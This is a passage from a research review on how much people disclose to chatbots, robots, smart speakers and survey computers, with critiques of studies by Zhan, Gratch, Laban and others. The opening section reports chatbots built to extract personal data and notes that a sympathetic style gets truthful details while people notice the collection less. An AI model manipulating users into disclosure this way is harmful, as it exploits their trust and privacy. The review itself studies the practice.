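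A separate language model counted the personal data in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names and hobbies to health conditions and bank details. Its results agreed well with those of a researcher who coded sixty of the conversations by hand. The table shows the amount collected, how risky people found each style, and the 40 people whom the researchers confirmed had given false details.

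| Style | Personal data collected | Perceived privacy risk | Share of the 40 people with confirmed false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Lower | 7.5% |
| Reciprocal | More than ordinary, less than the other two | Lower | 10% |
| Useful answer first, then request | Most, level with direct | Higher | 42.5% |
| Direct request | Most, level with useful answer first | Higher | 40% |

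Direct requests drew more data than the reciprocal style. Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the most effective strategy, but it ranked third out of four on the amount disclosed, so their claim holds only if the operator also cares about not alarming people. Park was right to worry that people would dislike impolite questions, but wrong about how they would respond. People complained about the direct chatbots, and one wrote "I felt like I was being interrogated", but they kept answering.

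The reciprocal chatbots collected less than the other two data-seeking styles, although all three asked questions at about the same rate. The reciprocal chatbots tended to ask about the problem the user had brought up, while the other two would break off to ask for a name and an age, as happened to someone who wanted advice on changing jobs. Disclosure was counted against a list of 103 categories, so a name, an age and a city count as three items, while someone who explained at length why they were ashamed of their drinking might add only one. The count measures descriptive disclosure fairly well, but probably misses most of the evaluative kind that reciprocity is supposed to bring out.

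The number of questions seems to explain why some models collected more information than others. The largest collected the most, partly by asking several questions at once, and people thought it asked for too much, though they did not rate it as riskier. "Most people just ask one question at a time", one user told it, applying a norm of human conversation to a machine. The Mistral model often stopped asking after the first few exchanges and collected the least. All three are well behind current models, which would presumably keep to a conversational style better.

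Participants disclosed almost nothing to the ordinary chatbots because the chatbots hardly ever asked. People do tell such assistants a great deal in everyday use, but a twenty-minute experiment gives them little reason to.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a plain web form, shown before the chat, that invited people to give personal details in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24% of people gave any, while more than 90% of those who talked to the data-seeking chatbots disclosed something. Only 6% filled in the whole form, while over 80% answered all of a chatbot's requests. The chatbots' users also gave fuller answers, often including a story.

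This large gap fits the idea that people find it hard to ignore a question from something that talks. But the form also differed from the chatbots in other ways. It was openly voluntary, and people saw it before they had got anything from the chatbot, whereas the chatbots asked their questions when users were already waiting for help. To isolate the effect of conversation, the researchers would have needed a form that interrupted people halfway through, or a chatbot that opened by saying every question was optional.

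### More truthful answers

Moon's result concerned how much people would reveal. The chatbot experiment also measured how risky the exchange felt and how much of what people said was true. People who talked to the reciprocal chatbots trusted them as much as those who talked to the ordinary ones, and thought their questions just as relevant and justified. They were also no more likely to report giving false details. With the direct chatbots and those that gave a useful answer first, people reported more false and incomplete answers. Some said so openly, including one who gave the name Josh and added that it was fictitious, for safety.

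Participants may have misreported whether they lied to the chatbots, so Zhan and colleagues compared what they had told the chatbots with the records of the website that had recruited them. They sampled 140 participants, half of whom had admitted to giving false details. In 61 cases the conversation contained something checkable, such as an age or a country, and 57 of those participants had reported their own honesty correctly. The 40 people in the table are those who said they had lied and whose records confirmed it. The check could not cover health, money or feelings, because there were no records to compare.

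These lies hid nothing from the researchers, who could already see the true details on the recruitment website, so a participant thinking about who would receive the information had no reason to lie about their age. The participants who lied seem to have been reacting to the chatbot's manner, as people do when a pushy stranger asks where they live. The lies are better evidence for the Media Equation than the amounts disclosed, provided that the participants realised what the researchers could see.

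The success of the reciprocal style depends on more than the number of answers it produces. Direct requests produced more answers than sympathy did, but an unknown share of them were false, and people were less wary when they answered a sympathetic machine. An operator who needs reliable information about one person may therefore do better with sympathy, and the person is also less likely to notice that anyone is collecting it.

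It is harder to say how much of this is reciprocity in Moon's sense, because the reciprocal chatbots did several things at once. They told stories about other people and disclosed nothing about themselves. A few participants disliked the stories, calling them inauthentic or unnecessary, and one asked why the chatbot wanted to know, given that "You're just an AI". Nobody complained about the sympathy. The chatbots also promised confidentiality and refused to judge, either of which could make people more honest without any reciprocity.

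## Fear of judgement and the belief that a person is listening

Avoiding judgement may have helped Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbots get truthful answers. If the concealment prediction is right, people should hide more from a machine the more it seems like a person. Survey researchers have studied for decades what people hide from human interviewers, because socially desirable responding distorts their figures on drinking, drug use and sex.

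### Measuring what people hide

Researchers seldom know the true answer to an embarrassing question, so they usually look for signs of untruthful answers by asking it in two ways. Suppose a clinic randomly assigns half of 1,000 patients to tell a nurse how much they drink and the other half to fill in a form alone. The two halves should drink about the same amount. If 20% of the nurse's patients admit to heavy drinking, against 26% of those who fill in the form, then about six in every hundred probably hid it from the nurse.

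Those percentages are invented, but the ratio between them is realistic. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, cite Tourangeau and Yan's review of seven studies on illegal drug use. Typically, about 1.3 times as many people admitted using drugs when they filled in the answers themselves as when an interviewer asked.

This method assumes that the higher figure is closer to the truth. That assumption is fairly safe for heavy drinking, though a few people exaggerate their troubles to win sympathy. Even the higher figure may be too low. Gnambs and Kaspar note that surveys have underestimated smoking rates by up to nine percentage points compared with biological tests.

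Researchers can also ask questions to which the flattering answer is almost certainly false. The Crowne–Marlowe scale, a standard questionnaire, includes a question about whether people have ever deliberately said something to hurt someone's feelings. Nearly everyone has, so a person who denies it is probably trying to look good. This method needs no comparison group or outside record. However, it measures a general wish to look good, and someone who gives the flattering answer may still report their drinking accurately.

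### From interviewers to forms

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared how much personal information people disclosed on a computer with how much they disclosed to an interviewer or on paper. On average, people disclosed 0.33 standard deviations more on the computer. The results varied a great deal, and the average fell to 0.21 without the six most extreme experiments.

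The computer's advantage in disclosure was much larger over interviewers (an effect size of 0.62) than over paper (0.20). If disclosure follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.62 means that nearly three-quarters of the people interviewed disclosed less than the average person at a computer. The advantage was also larger for sensitive subjects such as mental health, crime and drugs (0.35) than for other subjects (0.16), and larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults.

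People told a computer more than they told an interviewer, which is hard to reconcile with the equality prediction. Plain text was enough to make Reeves and Nass's students polite. A defender of the Media Equation could argue that a form on a screen is hardly a social actor, but would then have to explain why text was enough to make people polite and not enough to make them guarded.

Most of the computer's advantage over an interviewer probably comes from the interviewer's absence, which a paper form offers too. The computer's smaller advantage over paper needs another explanation. Weisband and Kiesler suggest that people at a computer have an illusion of privacy and feel that their answers "disappear" into the machine. Consistent with this, Gnambs and Kaspar describe a finding that teenagers with a parent in the room under-reported their drinking and marijuana use on paper, where anyone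 could read their answers, but that the parent's presence made no difference on a computer.

Gnambs and Kaspar's meta-analysis compared only paper and computer surveys, using 460 results from 125,672 people. It confirmed that people admit more on computers, particularly about highly sensitive behaviour and when they answer individually. In some of the computer surveys, a recorded voice read the questions over headphones, but people admitted no more in these than in text surveys.

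The computer's advantage has shrunk over time. Weisband and Kiesler calculated an effect of 0.63 for experiments published up to 1982, and a significantly smaller one for those published from 1992 to 1994. They had expected this decline because they thought people who know little about computers are careless about what they type into them. But students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults, did not show a smaller effect, and they cite a study in which computer scientists disclosed more on a computer than other people did. They also suggest that computer forms had come to look more like paper ones, which may have reminded people that somebody would assess their answers.

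Weisband and Kiesler's review of forms found a disclosure advantage of 0.62 over human interviewers. Zhou and colleagues' recent review looked at machines that stood in for a human partner, and found that people disclosed about equally to machines and humans. The comparison is loose because the topics also differ, but it fits the concealment prediction that people lose their reason to tell a machine more as it becomes more like an interviewer.

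### Giving the computer a face

Experiments that vary only the machine's appearance test this more directly. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not make people hold back, although a real interviewer did. A moving face may have more effect. *When the Interface Is a Face* (Sproull, Subramani and colleagues, 1996) reports that people presented themselves more positively to a computer with a talking face than to one that displayed text.

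In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) paid 113 people in and around Carnegie Mellon University to discuss their health habits with either Pearl, a nursing robot about 1.35 metres tall, or an animated figure modelled on it. The figure appeared either on a monitor or projected on a large screen. Of the people who got the real robot, half watched it by live video on the same kind of large screen and half sat just over a metre from it. In every version the machine spoke and the person typed. Most of the questions were about habits such as exercise and flossing, but a few came from the Crowne–Marlowe scale, including the one about hurting someone's feelings.

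The table shows how many words people wrote about their own bad behaviour, followed by their average questionnaire ratings of the machine.

| | Figure on monitor | Figure on large screen | Robot by live video | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Words about own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Feeling of presence | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Lifelikeness | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
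| Trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |

People wrote significantly less to the robots than to the animated figures, but their answers do not show that they lied to the robots. Powers and colleagues checked whether people admitted to hurting someone, neglecting a person in need, being a poor listener or treating obnoxious people badly, and found no consistent difference between the machines. People who talked to a robot were slightly more likely to deny such things, but chance could explain that. People mainly withheld detail. The person who drinks wine to get to sleep might tell the robot about the drinking but leave out the shame and the father.

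The robot's physical presence made no difference, since people wrote as little to it on video as they did in the same room. How present it felt doesn't explain the result either. The robot on video felt about as present as the figure on the monitor (4.3 against 4.2), yet people wrote far less to the robot. People also rated the robots as more trustworthy than the figures but told them less, which counts against the assumption that trust leads to disclosure.

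Powers and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to fear of being evaluated, but they did not measure that fear. Distraction could also explain the shorter answers, since people who had talked to the robot in the room remembered on average 1.4 of the activities recommended for keeping the mind active, against 2.5 for those who had talked to the animated figures. Lost records and skipped answers also left fewer than ninety people in the analysis of word counts, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

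*From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on human–AI interaction, describes a similar result for on-screen chatbots. In a counselling session, people disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual cue in its interface, especially if it had an introverted personality.

A chatbot's conversational skill may matter more than its appearance. Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance on socially desirable responding*, varied whether a chatbot had a body on screen and how relevant its replies were. On sensitive questions, people gave more socially desirable answers to the chatbot with more relevant replies, and the body had a weaker effect. Leaving out the face may therefore not prevent fear of judgement, since a modern chatbot without one gives far more relevant replies than anything Schuetzler and colleagues could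 have built in 2018.

### Believing that a person is listening

In all of these experiments, people knew they were dealing with a machine. Someone may also be afraid because they think a human is listening through it. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the "mere presence" of another person in the room from the "mere belief" that somebody is judging one's answers in real time.

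A technique from drug surveys illustrates the difference. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. The interviewer is still in the room, and the respondent knows that somebody will read the sheet later, but people answer more honestly this way, apparently because nobody reacts to the answer in the moment.

To test the effect of belief alone, Gratch and colleagues kept the machine's appearance the same. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to be interviewed by SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who nods, smiles and says she is sorry to hear bad news. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, moved to symptoms, such as how easily they slept, and ended with what they were most proud of.

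The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing its lines. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity. Separately, they varied who really ran the interviewer, so some people who thought they were talking to software were talking to a hidden operator, and vice versa.

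People who believed that software was interviewing them reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6) and scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 against 59.8). Whether software or a person actually ran the interviewer made no difference to either score. One participant in the puppet group complained about the listeners next door and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

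Gratch and colleagues put the difference in fear at 0.75 standard deviations, but the averages and standard errors they report imply about half that. The difference in impression management is about a third of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical significance. They also excluded 85 people before the main analysis, most of whom had said after the interview that the interviewer was run differently from how the researchers had described it. Excluding them makes sense in a study of belief, but the remaining participants may be unusually trusting or unusually attentive to instructions.

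Neither scale measures what people disclosed. The journal version of the study, which Lucas led, also reports that people who believed they were talking to software showed their sadness more intensely, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose. USC Today, the university's news service, described them as "more honest about their symptoms". That is a reasonable inference, but the observers rated openness, and people can be open and still describe their symptoms inaccurately.

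### When people tell the supposed machine less

Other experiments on belief have had different results. In 2018, Ho, Hancock and Miner published one that used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. All the participants typed to a human partner, but the researchers told some of them that it was a chatbot. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on companion chatbots, 98 people took part. Some discussed their feelings about something that worried them, and others described their schedule for the day.

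Ho summarises the results in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. People felt better, more optimistic and better understood after discussing a worry than after discussing their schedule. These benefits, and the amount people disclosed, were the same whether they believed their partner was a person or a chatbot. Ho thinks this is because people instinctively respond to a computer as they would to a person, as the Media Equation holds.

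That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 98 people. With about 49 people for each belief, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Ho (2018) also reports in her doctoral dissertation that people's disclosure behaviour differed depending on who they thought the partner was. The summary mentions later work in which the gap between chatbots and people depended on the type of conversation.

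*Digital Confessions* (2024) suggests why an experiment might find no overall difference. In that study, 286 people talked to a human or a chatbot, which was either more or less empathetic. They rated what they had revealed as equally intimate in both cases. They feared the chatbot's judgement less but trusted the human more, and these two effects could have cancelled out. The study doesn't quite prove this, because only people's sense of anonymity directly affected intimacy.

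A larger experiment did find a negative effect of the machine label. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, recruited 492 German university students across two linked studies. The students completed a shortened version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers. Other students or PaLM 2, a Google language model playing six invented students, had written the partner's answers in advance, so no partner reacted to anything a participant wrote.

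When everyone thought the partner was human, people who discussed personal questions, such as one about a treasured memory, felt closer to a partner whose answers came from the model than to one whose answers came from a student (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). The model's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and people used slightly more of these words in return, as reciprocity predicts.

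The other study used 334 of the students and varied whether the partner was labelled as an AI or a person. Those who believed they were writing to an AI wrote about 8% less than those who believed they were writing to a person (about 182 words against 198) and felt less close to the partner (3.72 against 4.17). What they wrote was about as personal, as measured by the share of words about the self, emotions and relationships, which was about 34% in both groups.

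That measure is crude, though, because the software counts words such as "I", "happy" and "friend", so "I was happy to see my friend" scores as highly personal even though anyone might say it. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation, which is plausible, since people have little reason to befriend something that won't remember them.

*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also found that people told a chatbot more when it was introduced as human. In the study, 22 adults talked to the same chatbot twice, introduced once as Chatbot D12 and once as Sam, a human research assistant. The questions were about physical health, work, social life and personal goals. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that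 people wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. However, their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction changed people's behaviour without changing their beliefs, which would make the change a mindless response of the kind Nass and Moon described. But each person met both partners and could see that only the introduction had changed, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and behaved accordingly. With 22 participants, a few people doing this could have produced the effect.

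### Shameful facts and friendly talk

One way to reconcile these results is that a machine label helps when people have something to be ashamed of but hurts when they are asked to make friends. The table shows what each experiment had people talk about and what happened when they thought their partner was a machine.

| Experiment | People | Subject | With a supposed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shechtman and Horowitz | 130 | Ranking survival items | Fewer words, far fewer remarks about the relationship |
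| Gratch and colleagues | 154 | Symptoms and mood | Less fear of judgement, less impression management |
| Ho and her co-authors | 98 | A worry, or the day's schedule | No difference in disclosure |
| *Digital Confessions* | 286 | Intimate information | Equal intimacy, less fear, less trust |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | 22 | Health, work, social life, goals | Fewer words, stronger emotion |
| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | Memories and friendship | Fewer words, equally personal |

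The explanation fits both ends of the range, since people disclosed more to the machine in the clinical interview and more to the person in the friendship exercise. Weisband and Kiesler's finding that computers have a larger advantage on sensitive subjects also supports it. The explanation fits the middle of the range less well. People might be embarrassed about a worry, yet Ho and her co-authors found no advantage for the supposed chatbot, and the people in *Digital Confessions* were less afraid of the chatbot but did not tell it anything more intimate.

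The experiments also differ in what they measured, and this difference overlaps almost completely with the difference in subject. Gratch and colleagues asked about fear and the wish to look good, while the experiments in which people disclosed more under the human label counted words. The experiments in the table contradict each other on only one measure, the amount people disclosed, where Ho and her co-authors found no difference. Their experiment was too small to rule out an effect like the one Kleinert and colleagues found, so there is little real conflict.

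A simpler account is that the label separately affects how much effort people put into a conversation and how guarded they are. People make less effort for a machine, whatever the subject, so they write less. They are also less guarded, but this matters only if they have something to hide. People should therefore write more to a supposed human even when the subject is shameful, and an answer to a supposed machine could be both shorter and franker. The person with the wine might tell a chatbot "about a bottle a night", but give a nurse three sentences about a stressful job and the odd glass with dinner.

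None of the experiments in the table could detect that pattern, because none compared people's answers with an outside record. A researcher could test for it by recruiting people whose drinking shows up in a blood test, telling half that a person is reading their answers and half that a machine is, and asking everyone about both alcohol and a treasured memory. If the effect of this belief depends only on the subject, those who think a machine is reading should write more about alcohol and less about the memory. If effort and guardedness are separate, they should write less about both, but the drinking they report should still match the blood test more closely.

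## The same questions from a person, a robot and a smart speaker

The experiments on fear of judgement varied how a machine looked, or whether people believed it was a machine. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, instead had the same people answer questions from a man, a humanoid robot and a smart speaker, and recorded the answers in a soundproof room. If the equality prediction is right, people should have said about the same amount to all three. If the gradient prediction is right, they should have said more to the robot than to the speaker, since the robot has a body and a gaze as well as a voice.

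### Three experiments in Glasgow

The robot was NAO, a small humanoid with a childlike build and a high voice, and the speaker was a Google Nest Mini. Laban controlled both machines, pressing a button to play each scripted line (the Wizard of Oz method). He was also the human partner in all three experiments. He followed the machines' script and stayed silent while people answered, though he nodded and moved as he normally would. The researchers told participants that the machines ran by themselves and that nobody would actively listen to conversations with them, although the recordings would be analysed later. They also explained that the speaker had no connection to Google.

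Each participant talked to all three partners in random order. In experiment 1, 26 Glasgow students got one question from each partner, about academic assessment, student finances or balancing university with the rest of life. In experiment 2, 27 native English speakers got two questions from each, drawn from work, money, social life, hobbies, family and romantic relationships. Experiment 3 repeated this design with 61 people and questions about work and leisure, relationships, and physical and mental health. NAO also nodded every few seconds there while people spoke, to bring it closer to a human listener. Every experiment randomly assigned topics to partners.

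| Average | Person | Robot | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, experiment 1 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Words, experiment 2 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Words, experiment 3 | 127 | 86 | 85 |
| Self-rated disclosure (1 to 7), experiment 1 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| Self-rated disclosure, experiment 2 | 4.12 | 3.87 | 2.97 |
| Self-rated disclosure, experiment 3 | 3.63 | 3.26 | 2.98 |
| Sentiment (−1 to +1), experiment 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
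| Sentiment, experiment 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment, experiment 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Voice pitch (hertz), experiment 1 | 203 | 213 | 198 |
| Voice pitch, experiment 2 | 214 | 233 | 212 |
| Voice pitch, experiment 3 | 212 | 268 | 211 |

In all three experiments, people said between 35 and 43 more words to the person than to either machine. The gap was clearly statistically significant in experiments 2 and 3, but not in experiment 1, where 26 people gave one answer to each partner and varied widely in how much they talked. People also seem to have talked more slowly to the machines. The averages for experiment 3 work out to about 155 words a minute to the person and 130 to the robot, so the gap is proportionally smaller in speaking time than in words.

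This counts against the idea that people disclose as much to machines as to humans. It also differs from Zhou and colleagues' review, which found that people disclosed about equally to both. The topic may explain some of the difference. *Let's talk about it! subjective and objective disclosures to social robots*, an abstract for experiment 1, describes the information as "(non-sensitive)", so people had little to hide from the person.

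The person also differed from the machines in ways unrelated to having a body. Participants could see Laban paying attention to them, but they had heard that nobody would be attending to what they told the robot. Someone who gave the robot two sentences may have been treating it like a person who isn't listening. The researchers could have tested this by telling some participants that Laban was listening through the robot. Laban was also the only human partner, and a colder or warmer one might have changed the gap.

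### What the robot's body changed

People said almost the same number of words to the robot and the speaker. They said six more to the robot in experiment 1, one more to the speaker in experiment 2, and one more to the robot in experiment 3. But their ratings of the two machines differed. After each conversation, they rated their partner from 0 to 100 for agency, the ability to plan and act, and for experience, the ability to sense and feel. They rated the robot higher than the speaker on experience in all three experiments, and on agency in experiments 2 and 3.

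These results can't rule out a modest effect of the body on how much people say. In experiment 3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the robot and the speaker, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from 22 more words for the speaker to 24 more for the robot. A 20-word advantage would be nearly a quarter of a typical answer, enough to matter to anyone designing a clinic robot. But the body is very unlikely to have an effect as large as the person's 41-word lead.

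Laban and colleagues nevertheless conclude that disclosure depends more on an agent's embodiment than on the topic. They base this on a test that combined nine measures, including the length of answers, self-ratings and several properties of the voice. The test found differences between the three partners in every experiment, but none between the three topics. But one partner was a person, who differs from a smart speaker in much more than having a body, so the test could find a difference even if people treated the robot and the speaker identically. Comparing the two machines is a fairer test of embodiment, and the results of that comparison vary from one measure to the next.

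Self-ratings give the gradient prediction some support. In all three experiments, people thought they had told the person most, the robot less and the speaker least. But the difference between the robot and the speaker was significant only in experiment 2, where people had said slightly less to the robot. In that experiment they rated all three partners at the end of the session, and Laban and colleagues suspect that they inferred how much they had disclosed from their impressions of the partners. In experiment 3, people rated each partner straight after talking to it, and the robot's lead over the speaker shrank to 0.27 points. A researcher who used only the questionnaires in experiment 2 would have wrongly concluded that people told the robot more than the speaker.

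Pitch is the best evidence that embodiment matters. People spoke in a higher voice to the robot than to the smart speaker in all three experiments, and by experiment 3 the difference was about four semitones. Laban and colleagues suggest that people were adapting to a childlike body with a high-pitched voice. The voice alone might explain the difference, since NAO and the speaker always had different voices.

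The size of the effect in experiment 3 also needs some caution, because NAO started nodding in that experiment and its noisy joints may have affected the pitch measurements. The average pitch of people's speech to the robot was 34 hertz higher than in experiment 2, while their pitch to the person and the smart speaker hardly changed. But the researchers reduced noise in the recordings and kept the partners well away from the microphone, so people may instead have spoken at a higher pitch because the robot nodded. Even then, a higher pitch would not show that people revealed more about themselves.

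The sentiment scores, which came from software that rates the positive and negative words in a text, offer little evidence that embodiment matters. They differed between partners only in experiment 2, where people spoke more positively to the person than to the speaker, and the robot did not differ reliably from either. Sentiment did depend on the topic in all three experiments. For example, students spoke more negatively about money than about assessment.

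The topic also affected length more than the choice of machine did. In experiment 3, people spoke about 115 words on relationships and social life and 86 on physical and mental health. That 29-word difference was significant, while the robot and the speaker differed by only one word. The combined test for topics in that experiment narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051, where significance requires p < 0.05). Embodiment therefore had a larger effect than topic only if the comparison includes the human listener.

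Laban and colleagues think people hold back from a humanlike listener unless it also shows that it is following, as people do with nods and looks. This is plausible, but in experiment 3 a nodding NAO did no better than a smart speaker that couldn't nod.

### Sorting the answers by theme

Word counts don't show what people talked about. Someone could say 85 words each to a robot and a speaker, but tell the robot about the gym and the speaker about panic attacks. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) went back to the recordings from all three experiments to look for such differences.

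They first turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 384 of them) that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each answer is then a point in a space with 384 dimensions, where a remark about an overdraft is close to one about student loans and far from one about a sister.

The K-means algorithm then grouped neighbouring points into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Chiang and colleagues chose three clusters for each experiment. They gave the most central answers in each cluster to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrote a label and a description. One cluster in experiment 1 was labelled "Insufficient Lecturer Feedback". The researchers confirmed that each description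 was closer in meaning to its own cluster than to the other two.

Finally, they counted how many answers in each cluster had gone to the person, the robot and the speaker. If the partner made no difference, each should have received about a third. A chi-square test measures how far the counts depart from that by squaring the difference between each partner's actual and expected counts, dividing it by the expected count and adding up the three results.

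Take the cluster about physical fitness in experiment 3. It held 87 answers, 30 to the person, 34 to the robot and 23 to the speaker, and an even split would be 29 each:

(30 − 29)²/29 + (34 − 29)²/29 + (23 − 29)²/29 = (1 + 25 + 36)/29 = 2.14

If the true shares are equal, chance produces a value above 5.99 only one time in twenty, so 5.99 is the usual threshold for three categories. A value of 2.14 is well below it. None of the nine clusters reached 5.99, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that people keep to the same themes whether they are talking to a person, a robot or a smart speaker.

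### The questions had already chosen the topics

These experiments assigned topics at random, so a student whose robot asked about money talked about money. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have limited what people talked about, but a more serious problem is that the clusters seem largely to match the questions participants were asked.

In experiment 1, the three questions were about assessment, finances and university–life balance, and the three clusters were about lecturers' feedback, financial independence and university–life balance. The cluster sizes in experiment 2 are even stronger evidence that the clusters followed the questions. All 27 people answered each of the six questions once, and the clusters contained 28, 55 and 79 answers, very close to the 27, 54 and 81 that one, two and three whole questions would give. The smallest cluster was labelled as being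 about budgeting, the middle one about family relationships, and the largest about social life and leisure.

If a cluster is roughly the set of answers to one or two questions, then counting how many of those answers each partner received mainly tests whether the random allocation came out even, which it did, as expected. The themes in experiment 3 overlap more, so people may have had a little more freedom, but the researchers still chose the subject.

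The clusters are very broad, so they could also have hidden differences. Dividing the answers into three clusters reduced their total spread in the 384-dimensional space by only 15 to 18%, so most of the variation in what people said remained within the clusters. An answer about jogging and one about an eating disorder could both have been placed under physical fitness.

### How much the tests could have missed

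The most uneven cluster was lecturers' feedback in experiment 1. Of its 24 answers, 10 went to the person, 3 to the robot and 11 to the speaker, which is not a significant difference (chi-square = 4.75). Students may have avoided criticising their lecturers to the robot, or the robot may have asked fewer of them about assessment. Laban and colleagues published their data, so anyone could check. The split may also be due to chance, because with nine tests at least one would more likely than not look this uneven.

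Large differences could go undetected in larger clusters too. Suppose that in the fitness cluster the robot had received 38 answers, the person 29 and the speaker 20. The robot would have received almost twice as many as the speaker, but the chi-square value would have been 5.59, and Chiang and colleagues would still have reported no significant difference.

Failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one. To show that any difference is too small to matter, researchers use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say ten percentage points in the share of answers a partner receives, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Chiang and colleagues did not run this test, and their data would probably not pass it. The robot received 39% of the fitness answers, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so its true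 share could be anywhere from about 29% to 49%.

The counts for experiment 3 also contain an error. The experiment produced 366 answers, but the clusters add up to 382. The person and the robot have 130 answers each, while the speaker has 122. If each participant gave two answers to each partner, 61 people would produce 122 answers per partner and 65 would produce 130. Laban and colleagues recruited 65 people and excluded four because of technical failures, so those four may have stayed in the data for the person and the robot. The 16 extra answers are unlikely to change the outcome, but they make an even three-way split slightly wrong as a baseline.

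### Whether people put things the same way

Chiang and colleagues also tested whether people worded their answers similarly to each partner. Within each cluster, they compared the answers given to different partners using three kinds of embedding. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Scores from Word2Vec, an older method that represents single words, ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. Scores from BERT, a language model that takes context into account, ranged from 0.79 to 0.86. Scores from a third model, which they describe as sensitive to sentence structure, ranged from 0.27 to 0.49.

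They treated 0.5 as the chance level, and reported strong similarity because the Word2Vec and BERT scores were above it. But there is no reason for chance to be 0.5, and it can't be the same for three methods that score the same answers so differently. Averaged word embeddings tend to give high similarity scores to almost any two passages of ordinary English. The third model's scores were below 0.5, so if that were its chance level, two people's answers on the same theme would be less alike than two random texts.

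The researchers could have taken a better baseline from the same data by measuring how similar people's answers to the person were to one another. They could then have compared that with how similar those answers were to the ones people gave the robot. If the two figures matched, the partner would have made no difference to how people phrased their answers. Measuring similarity only within clusters also guarantees some of the result, because K-means had already grouped the answers by similarity.

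Other work already relies on the null result. Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025), in *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, cite it as a finding about the topics "people chose". They then compare 560 things that 21 university students said to a robot running GPT-3.5 with questions that people had sent to therapists on a counselling website. About 91% of the students' statements fitted a theme from the counselling data. However, the two groups differed in age and answered different prompts, and the robot steered each session with set questions about good and bad experiences. The overlap therefore doesn't show that anyone would take the same worry to both a robot and a therapist.

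### One robot with three identities

At a Dutch science festival, Neerincx, Edens and colleagues (2022, *Self-Disclosure to a Robot "In-the-Wild"*) had 80 visitors each talk about the Covid pandemic with one of three Pepper robots in booths. The robots had the same body but were meant to seem like different kinds of creature. One wore cat ears, purred and said it had disrupted an online meeting by playing. Another wore a red tie, scratched its head and admitted to booking an appointment at the wrong time. The third bleeped and said it had failed to clean because its battery was empty. Hidden operators chose the replies from four buttons.

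People could be as personal as they liked and could decline to answer, so they had more control than the Glasgow participants, although the questions were still fixed. They said an average of 110 words to the animal-like robot, 98 to the robot-like one and 88 to the human-like one. The differences weren't significant, and Neerincx and colleagues report that the robot's identity had no effect on disclosure.

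The study can't support that conclusion, because the identities didn't change how visitors saw the robot. In all three groups, visitors typically agreed strongly that Pepper was robot-like, agreed a little that it was human-like and disagreed that it was animal-like. The word counts also came from only 18 people, six for each identity, so the 22-word gap between the animal-like and human-like identities has a standard error of about 29. Loud music at the festival also made it hard for some visitors to hear the robot at all.

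As in Glasgow, the subject mattered more. People said about 29 words on the government's vaccination policy, but only 12 on pressure at work or home and 14 on their health. Only the gap between policy and work was significant. In an earlier survey, 51 people rated attitudes and opinions as the least revealing kind of disclosure, so visitors said the most on the least revealing subject. However, the policy question always came first, and people may just have run out of things to say.

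*From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) suggests that identity may matter when people do notice it. Participants worked with a robot manipulator that didn't look human, and they rated the teamwork lower when it disclosed more about itself, perhaps because personal remarks didn't suit a machine of that shape. Kang and Gratch's bodiless interviewer had a similar problem when it told people about its life.

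### Letting people choose the subject

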